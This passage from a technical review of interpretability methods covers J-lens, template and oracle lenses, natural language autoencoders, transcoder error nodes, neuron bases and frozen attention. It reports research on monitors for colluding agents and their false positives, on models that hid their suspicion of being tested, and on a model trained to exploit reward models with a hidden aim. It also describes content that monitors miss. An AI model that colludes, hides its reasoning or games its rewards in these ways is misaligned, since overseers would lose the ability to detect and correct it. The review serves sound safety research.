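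If 1 agent in 100 were colluding, only about 1 in 39 of the agents flagged at these rates would be a colluder. Words related to remorse were much more specific, appearing for 51 colluders and 3 honest agents. Searching for those words alone would raise the share to about 1 in 7 but miss half of the colluders. Honest agents may be flagged less often in ordinary conversations, which offer less temptation to cheat. But the colluders had just read instructions to collude, so their readouts may partly echo the prompt, and an agent that decided to collude by itself might be harder to detect.

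Molinari and Bettineschi also compared methods by how often they gave a random colluding run a higher score than a random honest one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Averaged over four open models, a score based on collusion-related words in the J-space achieved 0.745. A method based on concepts shared by only one pair of agents achieved 0.921, but only 0.519 on scenarios where the agents had different roles. Classifiers trained on labelled activations achieved 0.993 on the original scenarios and 0.729 on those with different roles. The J-lens therefore seems most useful when nobody has labelled examples of the behaviour to train a classifier on.

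### From words to phrases

Two extensions in Anthropic's workspace paper address the single-token limit. The template lens has a vector for each of about 12,700 common words, including words made of several tokens. To build the vector for "blackmail", the researchers had Claude write short passages that stop just before that word would naturally appear. They then averaged the model's activations at the end of those passages and calculated

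t = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ_w − μ)

where μ_w is the average for the word, μ is the average for all words, Σ describes how activations vary, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. Multiplying by the inverse gives more weight to differences in directions where activations usually vary little. For example, suppose activations before "blackmail" differ from the average by 3 in a direction with variance 9, and by 1 in a direction with variance 0.5. Ignoring λ, the template has entries of 3/9 ≈ 0.33 and 1/0.5 = 2, so the smaller difference matters more.

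The template lens lists "blackmail" where the J-lens lists "black". The template lens's vectors also have causal effects. When asked the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake*, the model answered "German" instead of "Russian" after the researchers swapped the Tchaikovsky template for the Beethoven one. The template lens's readouts and swaps worked about as well for long words as for short ones, whereas the J-lens got much worse as words got longer.

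But the template lens has some of the tuned lens's problems. It sometimes skips to the answer in early layers, and a few words appear in many readouts where they seem irrelevant. A monitor could mistake these words for real content. The researchers filtered them out, which they acknowledge isn't a principled solution. Someone also has to choose the vocabulary in advance.

*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) describes another way to score multi-token names. The method proposes candidates from the source text and a first token, then compares a direction for each with the activation. Because a proposal could come from the text alone, the paper also tests whether the ranking responds to the activation by swapping in a different one while keeping the candidates fixed.

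The oracle lens uses a trained model, the oracle, to propose several phrases for an activation, without limiting them to a fixed vocabulary. A second model converts each phrase into a template vector, and a sum of these vectors with nonnegative weights has to approximate the activation. The researchers trained the second model first, then kept it fixed while rewarding the oracle for better approximations.

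In the email scenario, the oracle lens produced "expose his affair and" and "personal leverage over him". These phrases show who has leverage over whom, which a list of separate words can't do. At most positions, however, the lens's phrases were just predictions of upcoming text. Comments on the situation appeared mainly at punctuation, line breaks and the ends of messages, so a monitor would have to read those positions.

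A model that writes phrases can also make things up. Keeping the second model fixed limits this, because the oracle can't improve its score by training the second model to interpret false phrases usefully. But keeping it fixed also leaves much of the activation undescribed. The oracle lens explained 31% of the variance on average, after rescaling so that every direction counted equally.

### Natural language autoencoders

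A natural language autoencoder (NLA) tries to describe the whole activation, including the parts outside the J-space. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer takes an activation h and writes a description z of up to a few hundred words. The reconstructor sees only the description and tries to recover the activation. Training reduces the average of

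‖h − R(z)‖²

where R(z) is the reconstruction. Before this training, both copies practised on summaries of the text that had produced each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The finished NLAs explained 60% to 80% of the variance.

NLAs have helped in real audits. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, the NLA descriptions suggested that the model had decided the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. NLA descriptions also contained signs that Opus 4.6 suspected a test in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned this.

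The descriptions also contain many false statements. Given a text about Korean historical records, an NLA named a source that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring positions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training, even as reconstruction improved.

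*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that we should expect this, because reconstruction only tests whether a description identifies the activation. For example, the verbalizer might write "this text mentions King Jungjong" for every passage about Korea's Joseon dynasty, whether or not the king appears. The reconstructor can learn that this sentence indicates the Joseon dynasty and produce the right activation even when the description is false.

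Fraser-Taliente and colleagues showed that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely affects reconstruction, which is good evidence against a secret code in the wording. But a false claim about King Jungjong stays false when translated, so this test doesn't answer the objection. They also found that deleting true claims hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. This result is more relevant, but the difference was too noisy to verify individual claims. All these checks concern the text the model had read, and nobody can directly check a claim about what the model believes.

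NLAs can miss things too. In the blackmail evaluation, the model wrote that it suspected a test more often than NLAs detected that suspicion, apparently because the researchers sampled only 50 positions from long responses. What an NLA detects also depends on which layer it reads. On a model trained to exploit reward models, an NLA near the middle of the network revealed that the model knew about the reward models' biases, but one two-thirds of the way through did not.

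*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without saying it, and read them with NLAs built for the original models. The NLAs' descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of token positions. An auditor would usually miss the word by reading one position but would have a good chance of finding it by reading many.

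### Injected concepts in Llama-3.3-70B

A replication on the open model Llama-3.3-70B tested whether an NLA can read content that the model doesn't report. The experimenter built vectors for concepts such as "elephants" and "secrecy" and split each into two parts, one along the 2,000 directions to which the J-lens responds most strongly and the other containing the remainder. They then injected one part at a time, scaled to the same strength, and asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought.

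The model named the concept in 80% of trials that injected the J-lens part and in none that injected the remainder. The NLA named it every time in both cases. In ordinary text, injecting the remainder still multiplied the probability the model gave to the concept's name by roughly a million or more. A monitor that relied on the model's own reports would have missed the remainder's content entirely.

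The evidence for where the boundary lies is less convincing. The experimenter first used 200 directions and 16 concepts and got the opposite result. The model named the concept from the remainder about half the time and never from the J-lens part. The experimenter then tried several values and chose 2,000 because it gave the clearest separation. Those 2,000 directions cover about a quarter of the model's 8,192 dimensions and form an ordinary linear subspace, whereas Anthropic defines the J-space by sparse sums. A follow-up combined the J-lens part of one concept with the remainder of another. The model named a concept in only 3 of 12 trials. It was the J-lens concept all three times, but that would happen by chance one time in eight if both concepts were equally likely to be named.

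The result is therefore evidence that a model can fail to report content that affects it. It is weaker evidence that the J-space marks the exact limit of what the model can report. NLAs also don't fully replace the J-lens. In a preliminary test on line lengths, the J-lens showed the number of characters, while the NLA gave only vague descriptions.

### An independent assessment

Nanda's review, which Anthropic commissioned, concludes that the J-lens is good for generating hypotheses about a model's behaviour but less useful for confirming them. Nanda was very impressed by two of the audit cases. In the case of the fabricated search results, Nanda wouldn't have guessed on first reading that the model suspected a prompt injection. In the other, a model had been trained to exploit reward models, and many researchers had taken a while to find its hidden aim. Nanda would treat a suspicious readout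 as some evidence that something is wrong, but would want to confirm it with other methods. Nanda also wants more data on false positives and expects the lens to miss important things, as essentially all existing interpretability techniques do.

In Anthropic's tests with an automated auditor, the J-lens did moderately better than SAEs and about as well as NLAs in some settings, but much worse at explaining unexpected changes of language and reward hacking. Nanda suggests that reward hacking may be hard to recognise from single words, since "reward" has many innocent uses. Nanda still considers the J-lens worth building for Google's Gemini models, because it takes few resources and could serve as a backup to reading a model's written reasoning, which may become less informative as models learn to do more without writing it down.

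## Error nodes: activity that the features fail to reconstruct

An attribution graph shows how the model got from one concept to the next, whereas a lens can only list the concepts in an activation. But the graph doesn't record what causes an error node, so a path can't be traced back past one. On some prompts, most of the graph's important nodes are error nodes.

### Building a replacement model

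Ameisen and colleagues start by training a CLT, which has a separate set of features at every layer. The features at layer ℓ read the residual stream x_ℓ, and their strengths are

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ·x_ℓ)

where E_ℓ is that layer's encoder matrix, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The CLT then estimates the MLP output at layer ℓ by adding up contributions from the features at that layer and all earlier ones:

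ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ·a_1 + D_2→ℓ·a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ·a_ℓ

The decoder matrix D_k→ℓ determines what the features at layer k add to the estimate for layer ℓ. Training minimises

(sum over layers of ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²) + λ·(sum over features of tanh(c·‖d‖·a))

Here y_ℓ is the MLP's actual output, a is a feature's strength, d is all of that feature's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants. The tanh function rises quickly from zero and levels off at 1. If c·‖d‖ is 1, a feature with strength 0.1 adds about 0.1 to the second sum, one with strength 3 adds 0.995, and one with strength 30 adds barely more. The penalty is therefore close to a count of the active features and does little to discourage strong ones.

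The replacement model uses ŷ_ℓ in place of every MLP output. Errors compound because an error in one layer changes the input to the next, and the CLT was trained only on inputs from the original model. This helps explain why the 18-layer model and its replacement agree on the next token for only 50% of test prompts.

### Adding the errors back

To study one prompt more closely, Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, the numbers it divides by during normalisation, and every MLP output. They freeze the attention patterns and normalisation at their recorded values. At each layer and token position, they also add an error term to the CLT's estimate:

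ε_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

Since ŷ_ℓ + ε_ℓ = y_ℓ, the local replacement model matches the original's activations and output exactly on this prompt.

The error term guarantees the match, however bad the CLT is. Suppose an MLP triples its input but the transcoder only doubles it. On a prompt where the input is 2, the MLP outputs 6 and the transcoder outputs 4, so the error term is 2 and the total is correct. A transcoder that always outputs zero explains nothing about the MLP, but its error term would be 6 and its total would also be correct.

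The two transcoders behave differently when the input changes, because the error term stays fixed. If a researcher raises the input to 3, the original MLP outputs 9. The doubling transcoder and its error term give 6 + 2 = 8, while the zero transcoder and its error term still give 6. This is why Ameisen and colleagues also test their graphs with perturbations.

The doubling transcoder's error has a simple cause, since it always equals the input. A graph that treats the error as a constant cannot represent that cause.

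### Connecting the nodes

An attribution graph has nodes for the input tokens, the active features, the error terms and the most likely output tokens. Each edge measures one node's direct effect on another. For a source feature with strength a and a later feature with encoder direction r,

edge = a × (sum over ℓ of r·(M_ℓ·d_ℓ))

where d_ℓ is the vector that the source feature writes at layer ℓ, and the sum covers the layers between the two features. The matrix M_ℓ describes how the residual stream and the attention heads carry that vector to the later feature. Freezing the attention patterns and normalisation makes M_ℓ a fixed matrix for the prompt. For an error node, the edge is r·(M_ℓ·ε_ℓ).

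The edges into a feature add up exactly to its value before the threshold. Suppose two features are at the same token position and attention plays no part, so M_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged. The earlier feature has strength 2 and writes (1, 0) at one layer and (0, 1) at the next. The later feature's encoder direction is (0.5, 1), so the edge between them is 2 × (0.5 + 1) = 3. An error vector of (2, 0) adds an edge of 1. If there are no other inputs, the later feature's value before the threshold is 4, and a quarter of it comes from the error node. No edges lead into that node, so a researcher can't trace this quarter further back.

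### Two scores for a graph

Ameisen and colleagues calculate the replacement and completeness scores from the absolute value of every edge, with the edges into each node scaled to add up to 1. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, then the total influence of each node on every other is

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

A covers direct effects, A² covers paths with two steps, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its edges.

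Suppose the output gets 0.8 of its input from a feature and 0.2 from an error node. The feature gets 0.6 of its input from a prompt token and 0.4 from another error node.

The replacement score is the share of the influence on the output that comes from the prompt entirely through features. Here it is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. The error nodes account for the remaining 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

The completeness score looks at each node separately and asks what share of its input comes from something other than an error. It then averages these shares, giving more weight to nodes with more influence on the output. The output has a weight of 1 and a share of 0.8, while the feature has a weight of 0.8 and a share of 0.6:

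(1 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6) / (1 + 0.8) ≈ 0.71

Completeness is higher than the replacement score because it gives partial credit. It counts the feature's contribution to the output as explained, even though 40% of the feature's own input comes from error nodes. The replacement score counts only what a researcher can trace back to the prompt.

The gap between the completeness and replacement scores grows with path length. If every node gets 80% of its input from sources other than error nodes, completeness is 0.8 at any path length, but the replacement score is 0.8 for paths of one step, 0.64 for two and about 0.33 for five.

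This probably explains much of the CLT's advantage over per-layer transcoders, in which a feature writes only to its own layer. Ameisen and colleagues compare the two on the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the 18-layer model completes with "telephone". Completeness is almost the same, at 0.80 for the CLT and 0.78 for the per-layer transcoders, but the replacement scores are 0.61 and 0.37. On a different prompt, the average path had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with the per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the corresponding path length gives 0.60 and 0.40, close to the actual replacement scores.

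Both scores can understate an error's importance because they use absolute values. Suppose an output receives +5 from one feature, −4 from another and +1 from an error node, for a total of 2. The error supplies a tenth of the absolute input, so the output node scores 0.9. But removing the error would halve the total.

The scores also count every feature as explained, even if nobody has interpreted it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a stricter version on Neuronpedia that counts only features a researcher has placed in a group. The paper starts from graphs with 600 to 5,000 features and typically keeps 200 to 700 for grouping, so the choice of which features count can make a large difference to the scores.

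### How large the errors are

Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. Their largest CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features and an error of 21.7%, even though it has more active features per token (235 on average, compared with 88).

Other groups have since trained CLTs on open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) presents a software library for training them and tests it on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained one on Qwen3-8B-Base, a 36-layer model.

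| Model | Source | Reconstruction error | Completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | Ameisen and colleagues | 11.5% | 0.80 (one graph) | 0.61 (one graph) |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Ameisen and colleagues | 21.7% | – | – |
| GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B | *CLT-Forge* | 20–30% | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Zhuo and colleagues | 27% | 0.90 | 0.62 |

In these figures, reconstruction error is a poor guide to the graph scores. The CLTs for the smaller open models and for Qwen have similar errors but very different replacement scores, possibly because Qwen has more layers and therefore longer paths. The figures come from different models and prompts, so they don't establish which CLT is best.

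A 27% reconstruction error is larger than it sounds because it is a share of squared length. The missing vector is typically about √0.27 ≈ 0.52 times as long as the MLP output's difference from its average.

The errors are largest in the middle of the network. When Zhuo and colleagues gave every layer of Qwen the same number of active features, the error was about 5–12% in the first few layers and more than 40% in layers 15 to 19, which are 42% to 53% of the way through the model. In Sonnet 4.5, the workspace starts at about 38% of the depth. If Qwen is organised similarly, its CLT is least accurate in layers that hold abstract content.

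### A disguised request for malware

Error also varies between prompts. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request, disguised with scrambled letters and capitals, for an office macro that finds and steals passwords, and the model refused. The graph contained refusal features at the start of the model's reply, but almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error node, so the researchers couldn't trace how the model had recognised the request as harmful.

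The CLT's failure on such an unusual prompt isn't surprising, because it learned its features from ordinary text. But people who want to misuse a model have a reason to write unusual prompts, so safety researchers would particularly like to understand how the model handles them. An average score on ordinary text is little evidence of how well the CLT will do on such prompts.

Researchers at five organisations reproduced many of the original findings on open models. Their joint report, introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, lists error nodes among the method's main limitations because in many graphs they are common enough to stop researchers from tracing the important circuits.

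Unlike a blank J-lens readout, an error node at least shows where the features failed and how much the missing activity affected later features.

### What the error contains

The error could contain features that the dictionary hasn't learned, structure that a sum of sparse features can't capture, or noise that the model doesn't use. A larger dictionary would help only with the unlearned features.

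In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to separate these possibilities for SAEs trained on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map to predict each error vector from the original activation, then tested it on activations not used to fit it.

An unlearned feature should leave an error that a linear map can predict from the activation. Suppose an activation is a₁d₁ + a₂d₂, where d₁ and d₂ are orthogonal unit vectors, and the SAE has learned only d₁. The error is a₂d₂, the activation's component along d₂, which a linear map can compute.

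Other errors aren't linear. Suppose the SAE has learned d₂ but leaves it out of the reconstruction whenever its strength is below 1. The error is then 0.9·d₂ at a strength of 0.9 and zero at a strength of 1.1. No linear map can reproduce this, because its output would have to grow with the strength.

Engels and colleagues found that a linear map could predict about half of the error, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the SAE. The size of the error was more predictable still, with a linear function of the activation explaining 70% to 95% of the variation in its squared length. Larger SAEs also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones.

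Engels and colleagues then compared SAEs of different sizes with about the same number of active features. In the middle layers, the linear part of the error shrank as the SAEs grew, but the nonlinear part stayed roughly constant as a share of the activation's variance. When they trained new SAEs on each part, the SAE for the nonlinear part had a larger reconstruction error, and its features were less interpretable. They conclude that the nonlinear part probably contains fewer features that the original SAE has not learned than the linear part does.

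These results are good evidence that the error includes more than missing concepts, but the division into linear and nonlinear parts doesn't exactly match the possible causes. A dense signal confined to a few directions would also leave a linear error, even if no sparse features could describe it. The results also may not fully transfer to transcoders. An SAE only reconstructs its input, whereas a transcoder approximates a nonlinear function, so it can be wrong in more ways.

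### Whether the model uses it

Engels and colleagues also found that both the linear and nonlinear parts of the error made the model's predictions worse, roughly in proportion to their size. So the nonlinear part isn't just noise that has no effect on the predictions.

Gurnee found that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction harmed a model's predictions more than a random change of the same size did. Later studies found no such difference when the random change pointed from one real activation towards another. SAE errors therefore seem to affect a model about as much as differences of the same size between real activations do.

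Circuits built from SAE features also depend on error nodes. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports that removing the error nodes for the residual stream severely disrupts the model, so the interpretable part of the circuit relies on activity that nobody has interpreted. Some of the disruption could come from putting the model into an unnatural state, as with any ablation.

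However, the size of an error doesn't show how much it matters. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoders with MLP layers in which they kept only the most active neurons and added a trained linear correction. The neurons reconstructed the MLP's output less accurately than the transcoders did, but the resulting model's predictions were closer to the original's. Adding more terms to the correction reduced the reconstruction error without improving the predictions. Some of the activity that transcoders are trained to reconstruct therefore has little effect on the model's predictions.

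A transcoder can also lose structure even when its reconstruction error is small. Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report gives addition as an example. Other researchers have found evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using trigonometry. Attribution graphs for the same task instead show separate features for different combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table. These features can give the right output on each prompt without showing the pattern that connects the prompts.

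### Larger dictionaries and better training

Larger dictionaries reduce the error. As Ameisen and colleagues increased the size of their CLT for Haiku, its reconstruction error and the number of active features both fell. The graph scores for the 18-layer model rose with dictionary size, but with diminishing returns. If the nonlinear part of the error stays constant for CLTs as it did for SAEs, adding features will eventually stop reducing the error.

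Larger CLTs also take more computation to train. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model would take about 210 hours on a single H100 graphics processor. Training one with 5 million features for the 9-billion-parameter version would take about 3,844 hours.

Larger dictionaries can also make explanations harder to use, because their features become more specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them. They found none, and features became less general as the CLT grew. A researcher then has to group many narrow features by hand to recover the idea of "say 'during'".

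Zhuo and colleagues tried to use a fixed number of active features more efficiently. Their CLT activates the 360 features with the strongest effects, whichever layers they are in, instead of 10 in each of Qwen's 36 layers. After training, it activated 12 to 14 features in most of layers 10 to 22 and fewer than one, on average, in the last layer.

This reduced the error in layers 15 to 19, which had started above 40%, by only 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The error rose in the last nine layers, and the average error fell from 27.6% to 27.1%. The poor allocation of features was therefore only a small part of the problem.

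Since much of an SAE's error is linear, it might also help to give transcoders a skip connection, a linear shortcut from input to output. In tests on GPT-2 described in Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath's report, skip connections reduced the reconstruction error but generally didn't improve the replacement score. A shortcut carries forward everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers, so it can copy activity accurately without tracing it back to any feature.

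The researchers also trained a transcoder directly to make the replacement model's predictions match the original's. The KL divergence between the two sets of predictions fell from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore predict the original's output better while its features explain no more of the graph.

### Using neurons instead

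An MLP layer's output is exactly the sum of its neurons' contributions, plus a constant in some models. A graph with a node for every neuron therefore has no MLP reconstruction error, and Shabalin and Piotrowski give its replacement score as 1.

A graph of neurons has too many nodes to read, so researchers have to drop the weaker neurons, which brings the error back. When Ameisen and colleagues dropped all neurons below a threshold in 2025, the remaining neurons did substantially worse than either kind of transcoder on reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability.

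Newer results are more favourable to neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that circuits built from neurons can be as sparse as circuits built from SAE features. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's experiments on Gemma 3 4B, the most active neurons initially reconstructed each layer's output worse than its average value would. With the trained linear correction, they brought the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders could.

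The results for graph scores are more mixed. With 10 to 100 active units, neuron graphs had lower replacement scores than graphs from the Gemma Scope family of transcoders, but scored at least as high as graphs from another family.

Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in the late layers of Gemma 3 models, features closely resembling single neurons account for 58% of transcoder feature activations in the 1-billion-parameter model and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter one. The other features varied more between training runs, so two researchers who trained transcoders on the same model could get partly different explanations, even if their reconstruction errors were equally small.

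Transcoders still have an advantage for very specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases, looking for a unit that responded most strongly to each one. They found one among the transcoder features for about 76% of the phrases, but among the neurons of ordinary models for almost none.

### Can people interpret neurons?

A graph made of neurons is useful only if people can understand them, which depends partly on how often neurons mix unrelated concepts.

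Cammarata treats each neuron as two units, one for positive and one for negative activations. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of these units had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Cammarata argues that many apparent mixtures arise when neurons extend their role during training. For example, a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

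Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the audit includes. Someone who saw only the final version of the "diy" neuron might reasonably say it had several jobs.

Shone and Dunlap respond to two further objections to explaining models in terms of neurons. The first is that the meaning of a direction changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to relate neurons in different layers. They moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. The second is that models spread each fact over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap agree that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, but they found that these neurons generally represent related concepts, so the explanation is long but still readable.

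Neurons have also been useful in practical tests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to detect harmful text without training a classifier. The neurons detected it better than searches for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods.

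### How many neurons a model needs

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested how many neurons they could remove from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its many small MLPs, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations for each token raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) points out that the remaining 7.8% still amounts to 320 neurons per layer for each token, not counting a shared expert that Tigges and colleagues left intact. Ameisen and colleagues' largest CLT for Haiku uses an average of 235 features per token across all its layers. The comparison is rough because the models are different, but it shows why a neuron graph can be more accurate and still harder to read.

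inneratom-ai then measured how many neurons 23 open models need to stay within the same 2.9% limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number of neurons rose about twentyfold, because the largest model has so many more of them. If this trend continues, neuron graphs will keep growing as models do.

Neurons also make the edges less exact. In a transcoder graph, each feature's input is a simple sum of contributions from earlier nodes. In many recent models, a neuron multiplies two sums. Suppose one source contributes 2 to the first sum and 3 to the second, and another source contributes 1 to each. The product is (2 + 1) × (3 + 1) = 12. The first source alone would give 6 and the second alone 1, so the other 5 comes from the two acting together. Researchers need a rule for dividing that 5 between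 the sources, and a different rule would give a different graph.

Even when a graph includes every important neuron, the descriptions of those neurons are incomplete. Tigges and colleagues had AI agents write a description of each neuron, then had a model use the description to predict how strongly the neuron would respond to each token. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with these predictions recovered 73% of the performance that could be restored after removing the neuron. The other 27% comes from activity that the graph includes but the description doesn't explain. Transcoder features have the same problem. Human labels are usually too coarse to predict exactly when a feature will be active, which Ameisen and colleagues consider another major source of error.

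## Attention patterns that the graph takes as given

An attribution graph takes its attention patterns from the original model, so it shows what information each head moved but not why the head attended to those positions. This would be true even if the transcoder had no reconstruction error.

### Why the method freezes attention

Each term Aᵢⱼ·W·xⱼ in a head's output includes an attention weight, which the head calculates from scores s:

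Aᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / (sum over k of exp(sᵢₖ))

Each attention score depends on the residual stream at both the query and key positions. Changing xⱼ therefore alters both the information at position j and how much of it the head copies, and these two effects multiply. The attention weights also add up to 1, so each weight depends on the scores of all the other positions. The head's output therefore doesn't divide neatly into one contribution per feature.

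Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention weights so that each head's output is a linear function of what earlier features wrote to the residual stream. Each edge then has a definite value.

Suppose a head's attention scores for two earlier tokens, "Sally" and "sad", are 4 and 1, which gives attention weights of about 0.95 and 0.05. The head copies the name from "Sally", which adds 0.95 to the score for the output "Sally". Another feature on that token, "name of an aunt or uncle", supplies 3 of the 4 points in the attention score, but the head doesn't copy it. The graph has an edge of 0.95 from the "Sally" feature and no edge from the aunt feature. Yet without the aunt feature, both attention scores would be 1, and the head would add only 0.5 to the output score.

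When a model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because the word mainly affected where heads attended, which the graph takes as given.

Later methods keep the same simplification. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) freezes attention in its transcoder graphs. *ADAG* (2026) traces circuits through neurons instead, but it also ignores effects that pass through a head's queries and keys.

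*Legible-by-Construction* (2026) describes the QK circuit as already legible because anyone can plot an attention pattern and read it. But the plot shows only where a head attends. In the example, it would show a weight of 0.95 on "Sally", but not that the aunt feature was responsible.

### Aunt Sally and the end of World War II

Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which attention patterns weren't the interesting part of the computation. They also found many prompts where freezing attention made the graph essentially useless, and they describe two.

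The first is the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph links "Sally" features on the earlier token directly to "say Sally" features and to the output. It doesn't show why the model attends to that token, which is that "Sally" followed "Aunt" the first time and the current token is "Aunt" again. Continuing a repeated sequence like this is called induction. Researchers had already explained it in small attention-only models, so Ameisen and colleagues concede that their method could be seen as a step backwards here.

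The second example is a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. Haiku answers B. The graph traces this answer to the "B" token and to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)". It doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the right year, and the graph could look similar for a wrong answer.

Ameisen and colleagues found three features that seemed to be active on correct answers, and interventions showed that these features were crucial. The researchers could only guess how the features affected attention. One possibility was that heads attended to positions where the correct-answer features were active. Another was that the model marked "B" and "1945" as belonging together and used this mark to attend directly to the letter.

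The completeness and replacement scores don't reflect this kind of omission, because they measure only how much influence comes from error nodes. If a transcoder imitated every MLP layer perfectly, both scores would be 1, and the graph would still omit the match on "Aunt". *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of 0.77 for a GPT-2 graph of "The opposite of 'large' is", but that score doesn't measure whether the word "opposite" changed where the heads attended.

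### Interventions with attention held fixed

Ameisen and colleagues validated their graphs with experiments that had the same limitation. When they changed a feature in the original model, they kept the attention patterns from the unmodified run. In the "Sally" example, removing the aunt feature would therefore leave the attention weight at 0.95, and the feature would appear to have no effect through this head, just as in the graph.

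Holding attention fixed is a reasonable way to check the edges, since the graph makes no predictions about changes in attention. But a successful check isn't evidence that the graph includes everything important. Researchers could estimate what is missing by running each intervention twice, once with attention frozen and once with attention recalculated. In the example, the head's contribution would be 0.95 in the first run and 0.5 in the second.

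### Expanding the attention score

To explain an attention pattern, researchers can split the score into contributions from features, just as they split a feature's input into edges. The query position is the one the head writes to, and the key position is one it might read from. If x_q and x_k are the residual streams at these positions, then

s = x_q·(W_QK·x_k)

where the matrix W_QK combines the head's query and key weights. This is a quadratic form, in which every term multiplies something on the query side by something on the key side.

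Substituting an SAE's description of each residual stream gives

s = (sum over i and j of aᵢ·cⱼ·wᵢⱼ) + (terms involving constants or errors)

Here aᵢ is the strength of feature i on the query side, cⱼ is the strength of feature j on the key side, and wᵢⱼ is how strongly the head responds to that pair. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) points out that wᵢⱼ depends only on the weights, apart from an approximation for normalisation. The same wᵢⱼ therefore applies to every prompt, and the feature strengths determine which pairs matter in a given prompt.

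The score of 4 for "Sally" might break down as follows, with feature strengths in brackets and wᵢⱼ = 0.5 for the two pairs that interact.

| Query side | Key side: name of an aunt or uncle (3) | Key side: first name (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Current word is "Aunt" (2) | 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 | 0 |
| A name comes next (1) | 0 | 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1 |

The table provides the explanation missing from the graph by showing that most of the score comes from matching the current word, "Aunt", with a name that belongs to an aunt.

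Real expansions are much larger. With 100 active features on each side, one head has 10,000 feature pairs for a single pair of positions. Doubling the number of features on each side quadruples the number of feature pairs. GPT-2 has 144 heads, and a prompt of 1,000 tokens has about 500,000 pairs of positions, so a full expansion would have roughly 720 billion terms.

A few terms may account for most of an attention score. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) splits scores along directions derived from each head's weights. In a toy model, a few directions accounted for the score only when the tokens contained features that the head had learned to match. In Pythia models, the scores of heads from the name-completion circuit generally became concentrated in fewer directions during training.

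Researchers can also look for particular features instead of expanding all of them. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) compares how queries and keys vary together when a feature is present and when it is absent. In Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-4B, this comparison identified small groups of directions that heads use to match categories of words or to keep track of which items belong together. Researchers have to choose the feature in advance, so the method is better suited to testing a hypothesis than to finding an unexpected mechanism.

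### Finding the heads behind an edge

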